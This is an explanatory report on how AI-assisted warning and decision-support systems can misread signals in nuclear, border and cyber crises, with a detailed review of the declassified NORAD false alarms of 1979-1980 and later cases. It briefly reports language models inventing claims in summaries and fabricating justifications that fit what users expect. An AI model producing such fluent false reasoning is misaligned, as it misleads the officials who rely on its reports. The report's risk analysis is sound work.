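# How AI-assisted military systems can misread signals in nuclear, border and cyber crises

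## How a signal becomes a military judgement

Armed forces watch for attack with radars, satellites, intercepted communications and computer-network monitors, which produce far more data than people can read, so software reads part of it. A decision-support system is software that sorts, labels or summarises information, or proposes actions, for a person who decides. Some have followed fixed rules for decades. Newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI), and the newest include large language models, which learn from text, answer questions and write reports, but can state false things fluently.

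Any of them can contribute to a misreading, which is a wrong judgement about what an event is or what it means, made by a machine, a person or both. Most misreadings waste a few minutes of somebody's time, but they matter far more at a flashpoint, a dispute in which one event, real or imagined, could start or widen fighting. At a nuclear flashpoint, a government may mistake a harmless launch for an attack, or ambiguous work at a nuclear site for a bomb programme, and feel pressure to strike first. Along a disputed border, hostile patrols, aircraft and drones operate so close together that an accidental crossing can be mistaken for an incursion. At a cyber flashpoint, an ordinary outage or a spying operation can look like sabotage, and attribution (deciding who carried out a cyber operation) may take longer than leaders are willing to wait. In all three settings, the worry is escalation, a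 move to a more violent or dangerous level of conflict.

### From sensor to decision

In a hypothetical case, a civilian survey drone loses its navigation signal one night and drifts towards a disputed border, where a radar detects it.

At this point the drone is only an echo. Signal-processing software compares the echo with the background and registers a detection if it passes a preset limit. Missile warning works in much the same way. A large heat signature or a ballistic path above the limit automatically generates an alert, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). But the background always contains other signals, and some can resemble a launch. A 2011 rulebook for US missile warning, which newer rules may have replaced, lists aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites among them (Hayes, 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM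 Strategic Instruction 534-16*). An opponent can also use decoys or fake echoes, so that every later step uses false data even when it functions correctly.

Software then classifies the track as, for example, a bird, airliner or attack drone, usually with a score. If its training examples included no survey drones, it may give one the closest label it has, which could be "attack drone". *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem as a context shift, in which AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from those they were trained on. For example, a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The problem is worse for military classifiers because opponents hide their rarest and most valuable equipment, leaving few examples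 for training.

The system then combines the track with other data, such as flight plans, satellite images, intercepted messages and earlier reports. This fusion can expose errors, as when a radar track shows that a satellite detection was false, but it can also reinforce a wrong label. Suppose the survey company filed its flight plan an hour ago, after the database last updated, and a week-old image of the area around the launch point shows an enemy drone unit that has since left. The missing flight plan and the outdated image would both favour the label "attack drone". Probasco and colleagues add that a single busy sensor can flood the data stream, leading both people and computers to give it too much weight.

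Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology, wants software that fuses radar, live video, satellite imagery and classified intelligence reports. The software should display results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Because its inputs include intelligence reports, it can combine somebody's earlier interpretation with raw measurements.

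A person or a language model must then put the fused data into words. A model asked to summarise the data might write that this is the third incursion of the week when the log holds only one, and a reader could not tell from the prose that the sentence was invented. In one such case in 2026, a false intelligence report produced with AI help nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, according to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. Asking the model for its reasons is a weak check. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which models fabricated justifications that fitted what users expected, and other work in which such explanations made people more willing to accept bad recommendations.

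Doubt also tends to disappear during writing. A classifier score of 0.6 becomes "probable attack drone" in the summary and "attack drone" in the briefing. Probasco and colleagues compare two ways of reporting the same statistic. A report can give a 90% chance of an uprising, or it can list the indicators observed and add that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with those indicators. The longer version lets a reader ask how many past cases there were and whether this one resembles them.

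A person makes the final judgement. A fictional vignette in the online magazine War on the Rocks imagines a US warning operator who has less than two minutes to evaluate and report an alert, and whose new machine-learning tools no longer give access to the raw sensor data. The operator wonders whether the alert is a mistake but cannot check. Officials higher up may not even know that there is reason for doubt. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that text from generative AI can enter broader assessments without a label. Automation bias makes this worse, because people tend to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. Experiments have measured how often people catch such mistakes.

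Errors also spread between linked systems. *Technology and tactics* (Assaad and Williams, 2026) describes a hypothetical system in which one group of models detects departures from peacetime patterns and another detects oddities in intelligence and media reports. Their outputs feed a threat analysis, which goes to the leader and to a further group of models that proposes military options. A single early mistake would therefore reach the leader twice, in the analysis and in the options based on it, and the leader could easily mistake these for two separate pieces of evidence.

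### The event and the intention behind it

Even if every label is right and the object is a military drone on the wrong side of the line, it might be on an attack run, testing the defences or lost. The radar track may look the same in each case.

US warning procedure is largely limited to establishing what happened. Hayes quotes the rulebook's aim of giving command centres the "who, what, when, and where" of an event, which leaves out why it happened. A missile counts as a threat if it could endanger North America, US forces or allies, whatever its owner intended. Agahi (2026) makes the same distinction in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, arguing that AI may detect launches well but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a genuine threat.

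Chernavskikh and Palayer of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI sort decision-support systems into descriptive ones, which organise data, predictive ones, which anticipate events, and prescriptive ones, which recommend actions. They also distinguish puzzles from mysteries. Predicting where a ballistic missile will land is a puzzle, since physics constrains the answer and test flights supply data. An opponent's resolve is a mystery because nobody observes it directly, examples are few, and the opponent may not have decided yet. On this reasoning, a predictive system deserves much more trust about trajectories than about intentions, even if it displays both on the same screen with the same kind of score.

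Judgements about what has happened and what an adversary intends influence each other. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted a missile alarm partly because an American attack with only five missiles seemed unlikely, so his view of American intentions helped to correct a false report. But an officer who already expects an attack is much easier to persuade that a signal is one.

### Rules, classifiers and language models

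The software in this chain comes in three broad kinds, and they fail differently.

Rule-based automation applies conditions that engineers wrote in advance. For example, a system might raise an alert if the heat exceeds a set level and the path is ballistic. Messmer (2025) notes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that such systems give consistent, repeatable results. After a failure, investigators can usually trace which condition was met. These systems are weakest in situations the engineers did not foresee.

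Trained classifiers learn statistical patterns from examples, often ones that people have labelled. They can detect differences that nobody could write down as a rule, but it is hard to find out why a classifier chose a particular label. Developers can measure how often a classifier makes errors on a test set, but the result predicts its performance in a real crisis only to the extent that the test data resemble that crisis. Messmer points out that very little data from nuclear crises exists.

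Large language models work across many tasks, and their developers replace them often. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that the older military habit of testing a system once and then fielding it for years therefore does not work for these models. A Pentagon strategy from January 2026 requires adoption of leading models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which such models invented answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions, and up to 94% of questions about things that do not exist. The benchmark dates from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested. Writing a military summary with the source documents attached is also a different task, but the results show that the rate of invented answers varies widely with the question.

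Evidence about one kind of system only partly applies to another. A Cold War false alarm from a rule-based computer can reveal much about how crews behave when a screen shows an attack, how long they have and whom they call, but it can't be used to estimate how often a neural network would report a false attack. A classifier's false-alarm rate has no direct equivalent for a language model, whose one-page report may contain twenty claims, any of which could be wrong. Evidence about human deference and time pressure carries over best, along with the arithmetic of rare events, which applies to any alarm.

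### Thresholds, base rates and second sensors

A warning system can report a threat that is not there (a false alarm) or fail to report a real one (a missed threat). The alarm threshold is the strength of evidence at which the system reports a threat. Lowering it means fewer missed threats but more false alarms. According to the US rulebook, operators can adjust the balance between the two errors but can never eliminate erroneous reports. Hayes shows that US forces set that balance differently for different purposes. When warning of short-range missiles in a war zone, they favour speed and accept more false reports, because troops have little time to take cover. Warning of a nuclear attack on the United States is supposed to be unambiguous.

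How likely an alarm is to be real also depends on the base rate, the share of examined events that are real threats. Suppose a border system uses one sensor to examine 10,000 tracks a year, of which 2 are real attacks. The sensor catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless tracks. The table gives yearly averages for that sensor alone, then for rules that count an alarm only if a second sensor agrees.

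| Arrangement | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 | 9,998 × 0.005 ≈ 50 | 1.98 ÷ 51.97 ≈ 4% |
| Two fully independent sensors of equal quality | 2 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 1.96 | 9,998 × 0.005 × 0.005 ≈ 0.25 | 1.96 ÷ 2.21 ≈ 89% |
| Second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 2 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 1.96 | 50 × 0.5 = 25 | 1.96 ÷ 26.96 ≈ 7% |

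With one sensor, about 24 of every 25 alarms are false because harmless tracks outnumber attacks by about 5,000 to 1. Requiring confirmation from a fully independent second sensor cuts false alarms to one every four years, but raises the share of attacks missed from 1% to about 2%. Nearly all of the benefit depends on the sensors being independent. If the second sensor repeats even 4% of the first one's false alarms, about two a year get through, and about half of all confirmed alarms are false.

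The base rate changes in a crisis. If 200 of the 10,000 tracks were attacks, about 80% of the single sensor's alarms would be right, with no change to the equipment. It is therefore reasonable to take an alarm more seriously in wartime, provided the danger really has risen. If officials only believe it has, they will trust alarms that are still mostly false. Crises also bring more exercises, patrols and jamming, so the 0.5% false-alarm rate may not hold either.

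The classic statement of this problem is a computer security paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999). Axelsson assumed a small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them traces of real intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 98% would be false. Axelsson expected that a high share of false alarms would lead the security officer to ignore all alarms, including real ones. Axelsson acknowledged that the inputs were rough assumptions, but the conclusion holds under large changes to them.

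Independent confirmation means a second source that is not prone to the same errors as the first. US missile warning calls this "dual phenomenology", which War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes as two information sources that use different physical principles. Infrared satellites and radar are the usual pair, because sunlight that causes a false detection by a heat sensor should not affect radar. Two infrared satellites viewing the same spot from different angles help to locate a missile, but they offer less protection against mistaking another heat source for one. Accounts differ on when the rule applies. Saltini and colleagues describe two independent detections as a condition for any alert, whereas the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, treats them as a condition for launching a retaliatory strike. The difference matters because a single-sensor report that reaches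 commanders can prompt preparations even if it is not enough to authorise a launch.

Some safeguards also loosen when tension rises. Hayes notes that in peacetime, operators of the war-zone warning system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, a rule meant to prevent accidental releases. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one.

### Whether AI would help

Better software could make alarms more reliable. If a classifier cut the border system's false flags from 0.5% to 0.05% and still caught 99% of attacks, a single-sensor alarm would be right about 28% of the time, up from 4%. Developers are aiming for this sort of gain. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude. Other proposals would compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or detect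 odd readings from a failing sensor. Detecting such failures would be valuable because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms. Messmer adds that quicker analysis could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate.

Critics doubt that leaders would keep the time saved by faster analysis. If both sides analyse faster, each may expect the other to act faster and shorten its own deliberations. Chernavskikh and Palayer see the greatest danger where states keep nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes on warning of an attack, as Russia and the United States do. The Jamestown Foundation describes China as moving towards a similar posture. Critics also object that opaque systems hide uncertainty. An officer who has two minutes and cannot see why the software chose a label will probably pass that label on.

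AI could also weaken independent confirmation without anyone intending it. Infrared and radar sensors rely on different physics, but if one model interprets both pictures, or two models trained on the same data do, the interpretations may fail together. The system would then have moved from the second row of the table towards the third, and testing each sensor separately in peacetime would not reveal the change.

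Both arguments are mostly about systems that outsiders cannot inspect. The case for optimism rests largely on stated aims and lacks public evidence of lower false-alarm rates in a real crisis, while the case for concern rests partly on scenarios. Experts also disagree about how much AI is already used. Saltini and colleagues thought in July 2025 that the US was very likely integrating advanced AI into its nuclear command systems, but Shanahan wrote two months later that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate it directly. He regarded indirect influence, through nearby intelligence and conventional systems, as all but certain. In the request that Peck reported, the Pentagon sought alerts about space and missile threats that can go to an analyst or straight into automated workflows.

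## Missile-warning false alarms in the declassified record

The best public evidence of how often a warning system mistakes something else for an attack comes from the United States in 1979 and 1980. Congress investigated after a run of false alarms at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missiles and bombers, and researchers later obtained many of the secret memos officials wrote at the time. NORAD's computers followed fixed rules, so the memos are relevant to AI mainly for what they record about the people reading the screens.

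### What the counts measure

NORAD shared its warnings with three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's National Military Command Center; and a backup centre in Maryland. When data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts held a conference, which could escalate through three stages. Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted these conferences for the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

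| Stage | Who takes part and why | January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference | Duty officers compare what their screens and sensors show | 3,703 routine, plus 147 about a possible threat to North America |
| Threat assessment conference | Senior officers join, and forces take first steps to survive an attack | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | The president and all senior officials join | 0, and none in any earlier year |

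The senators' figures, 78 for 1979 and 69 for the first half of 1980, add up to 147 possible threats, not the 148 that some accounts give. Four is also a better count of threat assessment conferences than the five in those accounts. The fifth comes from *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, which adds an alarm on 6 June 1980 to the Senate's four. William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, dealt with that alarm on the day it happened. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers contained it below the level of a threat assessment conference, and the defense secretary told the president the same.

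Most of these conferences were routine and did not involve a misreading. Staff held them because a sensor had picked up something other than a threatening launch, or because somebody had moved or reconfigured a sensor. They averaged about four a day in 1979 and twelve a day in early 1980, and the senators did not explain the rise. The 147, which occurred roughly twice a week, are harder to classify. Each began with a detection that might have been a threat, and officers then decided that it was not. Nobody has published how many began with a firm but false report of an attack.

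In the released documents, officials individually describe at least eight clear misreadings from those 18 months: on 3 October and 9 November 1979, and on 5, 6 and 14 March, 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980. The true number is probably higher. Spokesmen told the senators that NORAD's computers or communications equipment might generate a false message two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of such errors before June 1980.

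The four threat assessment conferences were not an unusually large number. In June 1978, a computer error at a radar site set off one that lasted seven minutes. Odom (1978) told Brzezinski in *Daily Report Item* that it was the third that year.

### Alarms from 1960 to March 1980

In the earliest well-known case, in October 1960, a new early-warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. The radar had detected a real object, but the system misidentified it. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, says officers quickly understood that the report was false. It mentions no military response.

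Odom received a telephone call at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. One of three West Coast radars had reported, with high confidence, that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The rules required the Pentagon duty officer to move to a higher-level call that included Brzezinski and the defense secretary. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) explained that the officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Odom found it "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat its high confidence while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left.

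Officials disagreed about the cause. Two days after the alarm, Odom wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that the cause was still undetermined. A falling Soviet space object had come to seem less likely, and the software was supposed to recognise such objects anyway. But a year later, Hart and Goldwater attributed the alarm to a rocket body close to re-entry. The documents contain no explanation of what changed.

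The alarm of 9 November 1979 was far larger. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated missiles appeared on the live warning displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded to his superiors a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown explaining the episode to President Carter. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, because the scenario was written to look real. But SAC and the Pentagon also received some sensor data directly, and within a minute officers there noticed that it did not match the display. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, while the radars detected none and the infrared satellites, which were working normally, showed no launches. The officers in the conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

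By then ten fighters had taken off. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war had also taken off, without the president aboard. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also moved. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown's version is more likely, because he was writing in secret, within two weeks of the event, to a president who could check what he wrote. But he also had reason to be reassuring, and he ended with points to stress if Congress or the press asked.

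The false alarm then led to a diplomatic quarrel. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign, and Washington replied sharply. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Soviet worry was reasonable and that American officials had grown complacent about false alerts.

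Brown had assured Carter that such an incident could not recur, because nobody could now connect the test computer without warning everyone concerned. Test data reached the live system twice more within four months. On 5 March 1980 a computer at a new radar site in California matched a simulated target to a real one. The next day a satellite ground station in Australia transmitted test data as real after an operator set a switch to the wrong position. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), each error led to a missile display conference, and no forces reacted. Under the new rules, staff had notified all users of the second test 72 hours ahead and opened a voice line between them, so everyone knew at once what had happened.

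On the night of 14 March (15 March in the Senate's list), Soviet submarines fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Computers projected where each could land, and the area for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when the missiles turned out to have landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then, SAC had changed its readiness and the president's command aircraft had begun to roll. The sensors correctly detected the Soviet launches, and the misreading concerned only where the missiles were going.

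### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to check that its lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a circuit that reporters later priced at 46 cents failed in the communications equipment and began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

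The first burst of false warnings, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles, and the backup centre's showed 9,000.

On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m., SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that in less than two minutes SAC had ordered its alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, because any bomber still on the ground when a missile arrived would be destroyed. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also began to show missiles, and at one point it showed 220 as having already landed.

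Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks. NORAD's own data arrived by another route, so its screen showed nothing unusual and nobody there could see what its equipment was sending out.

The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But that kind of conference automatically set off protective measures, and a Pacific command aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was under way, then stayed up for several hours. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

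NORAD's engineers then restored the computers to the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June they reproduced it. A software fix installed after the first alarm failed to catch the error immediately, so SAC's crews started their engines again. This time officers did not escalate beyond a missile display conference, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, told the secretary of state that each June alarm had lasted about three minutes. He may have meant the time officers needed to recognise the error, which was much shorter than the time the forces needed to stand down.

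NORAD responded by changing the filler message so that it no longer resembled a warning and installing a screen that showed what it was transmitting. The Joint Chiefs ordered forces not to move in response to computer-generated data unless the sensors confirmed the threat, according to a Pacific Command history posted by the National Security Archive.

### The Soviet and Russian alarms of 1983 and 1995

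On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched several Minuteman missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov received repeated launch warnings at a centre near Moscow (UPI, 2019). He judged them false, partly because such a small attack made little sense. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust. There is no public log of the alarm to compare with the American logs, and no good evidence that Soviet forces changed their readiness.

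Accounts differ on what would have happened if Petrov had reported the alarm as real. In the popular version, he alone prevented a computer error from starting a nuclear war. Sceptics answer that his superiors would have waited for confirmation from ground radars, which would have detected nothing. The sceptics are probably right about the procedure, but nobody outside Russia can say how closely a frightened leadership would have followed it in a year when relations with Washington were very bad.

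In January 1995 a Russian radar picked up a research rocket that Norway had launched to study the northern lights. The rocket climbed steeply off Russia's northern coast, as a submarine-launched missile might. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear command system was activated (Inter Press Service, *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe*, 2019). Within minutes, the track showed the rocket heading away from Russia.

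Some writers call this the most dangerous false alarm on record because it is the only one known to have reached a head of state before it was resolved. Others doubt that Yeltsin ever considered a launch. Relations with the West were fairly good, a single rocket would have been an odd way to start a war, and much of the story depends on what Yeltsin himself told reporters. The activation of his command system is consistent with both views, because such a system is meant to come on before anyone knows whether a warning is real.

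### Where the errors arose

Only three of these alarms came mainly from sensors or from how the system interpreted them: the moon echoes of 1960, the Oregon radar track of October 1979 and the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983. Equipment or software caused the alarms of 5 March, 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980, and an operator caused the one on 6 March. The November 1979 alarm may belong with either group, since NORAD's commander could not say whether a person, a computer or both had failed. The Norwegian rocket alarm resulted from a failure of notification. The Soviet training launch fits none of these categories, because the equipment apparently worked and the projected landing area was too wide.

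Most of the American errors arose after the sensors had collected their data, so checking the sensors exposed them quickly. An error in the sensor itself took longer to rule out. In October 1979, officers had to wait until a second radar had detected nothing and no missile had landed.

That check was possible because SAC and the Pentagon received data directly from the satellites and the newer submarine-warning radars, as well as NORAD's analysis of them. Data from all the other sensors reached them only through NORAD. If they had received only NORAD's analysis, the false numbers of 3 June would have been much harder to dismiss. If modern software processes sensor data before anyone sees it, the people who receive only its conclusions cannot make the comparison that worked in 1979 and 1980.

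In June 1980, the faulty chip inserted random twos that showed each command post a different attack, so experienced officers distrusted the warnings almost at once. The simulated attack of November 1979 was coherent, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell it from a real one. A fluent but false report from a language model would probably resemble the November case more than the June one, though the Cold War record provides no way to test this.

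### How close the alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June 1980 alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war. They argued that people had correctly evaluated the machines' false data, that starting the bombers' engines was a prudent way to protect them, and that many more steps, all under senior civilian and military control, lay between that and an attack. GAO's auditors, however, wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both judgements can be true, because an alarm can frighten another government without coming close to causing a launch order.

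The most famous evidence for a closer call comes from a 1996 memoir by Robert Gates, who had worked on the White House security staff and later ran the CIA. Gates told the story as he remembered hearing it from Brzezinski. He wrote that on 9 November 1979, Odom woke Brzezinski by telephone at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive repeated the story as fact in 2012, as did Inter Press Service in 2019.

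Doubts about the story have grown since, and the 1979 documents fit it poorly. Officers saw anomalies within a minute and dismissed the alarm in under six minutes, which leaves little time for three calls with pauses between them. They never convened the conference that would have included the president. When Senator Hart asked NORAD why nobody had told Carter or Brown at the time, the briefers replied that the warning had looked very probably false almost from the start, and they did not mention a call to Brzezinski.

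The hour and the sudden jumps in the reported number of missiles fit the alarm of 3 June 1980 better. That alarm began in the middle of the night, and a later National Security Archive posting quotes Odom as saying he monitored the call and found it "eerie". Brzezinski or Gates may have merged two alarms. Without a record of the call, the story is weak evidence that a president was ever a minute away from having to decide.

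A stronger reason for concern is what might have happened under other conditions. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the Archive, points out that a Soviet missile test might have coincided with a false alarm, or that officers might have been jumpier during a confrontation and launched the bombers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that tension was low in November 1979, which helped officers to be sceptical, but rose sharply within weeks when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The coincidence Sagan describes is plausible, since the real Soviet launches of March 1980 fell between two false alarms caused by NORAD's equipment.

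The June alarms partly answer the point about tension, because officers still recognised them as false within minutes even though relations were much worse after the invasion. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also did not lead to war. But this sample is too small to reveal a danger that occurs once in a hundred alarms.

Sagan also argues that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape let officials avoid asking why the system was so vulnerable to such errors. The history of the November alarm supports him. NORAD had recognized the risk of testing on the live computer and asked for a separate one, but the request failed for lack of funds. It got a separate test facility only after the alarms.

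The danger of a false alarm also depended on war plans. In the late 1970s the United States added an option to launch its land-based missiles on warning, before any attacking warheads had landed. In the autumn of 1979 Odom argued against relying on it because the warning systems were "just not good enough" (National Security Archive, 2019). The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair thought the option had weakened an older safeguard of waiting for proof that an attack was in progress. In 1980 officers could spend extra minutes comparing screens without harm, but under a plan to launch on warning those minutes would have left less time to decide.

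After the June alarms, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might detect the American alert and respond with their own. An unnamed official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. During the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a partly automated system that let a few officers in a bunker launch a retaliatory strike if nuclear weapons had exploded and they had lost contact with their leaders. It was designed to guard against a surprise attack on Moscow, but it left fewer people who could notice a mistake.

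Repeated false alarms can also lead people to ignore a real one, and Brown wrote to Carter that he was determined to prevent this. Hart and Goldwater noticed some confusion at the command posts even after everyone knew the data were false, and they asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began during that confusion. No exercise or alarm in the public record shows whether they could have.

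On this evidence, the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not bring the country close to war. Four of them, on 9 November 1979 and on 14 March, 3 June and 6 June 1980, were near misses in the narrower sense that military preparations began before anyone had corrected the error. Brown became less confident in the warning system over that period, though he trusted the people who read the screens as much as before. The November alarm had left him considerably reassured about the whole system, but in June he told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious".

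### What is still secret

The Senate's counts stop at June 1980, and few public counts cover the years after the mid-1980s. GAO testified in September 1985 that false events had not stopped, and that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without setting off alerts. Researchers estimating the yearly risk of accidental war have had to rely on the American counts, which cover one country over a few years.

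Even the famous cases are only partly declassified. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report written eleven days after the first June alarm, was not released until January 2025. It describes a conference call to make sure every command knew what to do after a missile warning, but censors have removed the passage that follows the words "It was made clear that". At the time, officials also tried to limit publicity. Brown promised Carter that he would be brutally honest internally but seek as little publicity as possible. In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski (1980) noted that the summary of the 3 June alarm sent to Congress was short enough to serve as a press release if the news leaked.

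There is no Soviet or Russian series comparable to the Senate's. The 1983 alarm is public mainly because people involved in it talked about it years later, and the 1995 alarm mainly because Yeltsin talked about it. The total number of serious alarms from Soviet systems is unknown and could be far higher than two. There is almost no public record of false alarms in China, India, Pakistan or North Korea. This may be because their warning networks are smaller and generate fewer alarms of any kind, or because of secrecy. China's case matters most for the future because the country appears to be moving towards launch on warning.

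## How often a misreading has led to fighting

None of the known missile alarms ended in a nuclear launch. In other settings, false information has come shortly before real fighting. Researchers have used two methods to estimate how often a misreading leads to fighting. Some count past wars by cause, but misread signals caused few of them. Others model the steps from a false alarm to a nuclear launch, but they have no nuclear war to check the result against.

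### How wars between states have begun

A misread signal should matter most when a state strikes pre-emptively, because the state is acting on a belief that an opponent will attack within days or hours. A preventive strike is a response to the fear that an opponent will become more dangerous later.

The Carnegie Council reports that in 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three pre-emptive wars in about a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. Standard lists contain several dozen wars between states over that period, so pre-emption accounts for a small share. The Council adds that preventive wars are much more common, at least judging by the reasons attackers give.

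This count is a poor measure of misreading because a pre-emptive attacker may be right about the danger, and a misreading can widen a war even when nobody fears an imminent attack. Some of the three cases are also disputed. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in work discussed on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, accepts the standard view that Germany fought a preventive war in 1914 and finds that Russian and French leaders thought in similar terms.

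Trachtenberg has also questioned whether accidental wars happen at all. In the historian Hal Brands's summary of the argument, countries tend to avoid war when neither side really wants it, though leaders do misjudge how wars will turn out. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, defines an accidental war as one that breaks out without anyone deciding to go to war. The First World War is the usual example, but Quackenbush says modern research traces it to deliberate choices. War on the Rocks' *The Danger of Inadvertent War in the Next Four Years* disagrees and calls it inadvertent, arguing that Austria-Hungary would never have attacked Serbia if it had known what would follow.

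Much of this disagreement is about words. Quackenbush's question is whether anyone chose war, and the question in War on the Rocks is whether anyone wanted the war they got. Neither question covers a government that deliberately chooses to fight because of a false report. Even if Trachtenberg is entirely right, such wars remain possible, and they are the ones a faulty warning or intelligence system could cause.

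The sceptics' best evidence is that leaders have backed away from wars they did not want. The MIT Center for International Studies points out that in 1962 American officials held off retaliating after Soviet troops in Cuba shot down a spy plane. Pottinger and Turpin (2024) go further and warn that Taiwan and the United States could weaken deterrence by being too afraid of accidents. But leaders in 1962 had days to decide, while a missile warning leaves minutes, so this record is weaker evidence about nuclear alarms than about clashes at sea or on a border.

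### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in international waters. The U.S. Naval Institute (2008) treats this attack as beyond doubt. President Lyndon Johnson protested and sent a second destroyer to join the Maddox. Two nights later the ships reported another attack, which almost certainly never happened, and Johnson ordered the first American air raids on North Vietnam.

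American analysts thought an intercepted message showed that North Vietnamese boats were preparing to attack, though it probably concerned the salvage of boats damaged two days earlier. Their warning reached the destroyers before any contacts appeared on radar, so the crews already expected an attack. In darkness and bad weather, radar contacts appeared and vanished. Sonar operators reported many torpedoes, but they were most likely hearing noise from their own ship as it turned. Within hours the commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, cabled that freak weather and overeager sonar operators could explain many of the reports, and recommended a full evaluation before any further action. NSA's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an internal history by the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, quotes James Stockdale, a Navy pilot who was at the scene that night,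 as saying "there were no boats".

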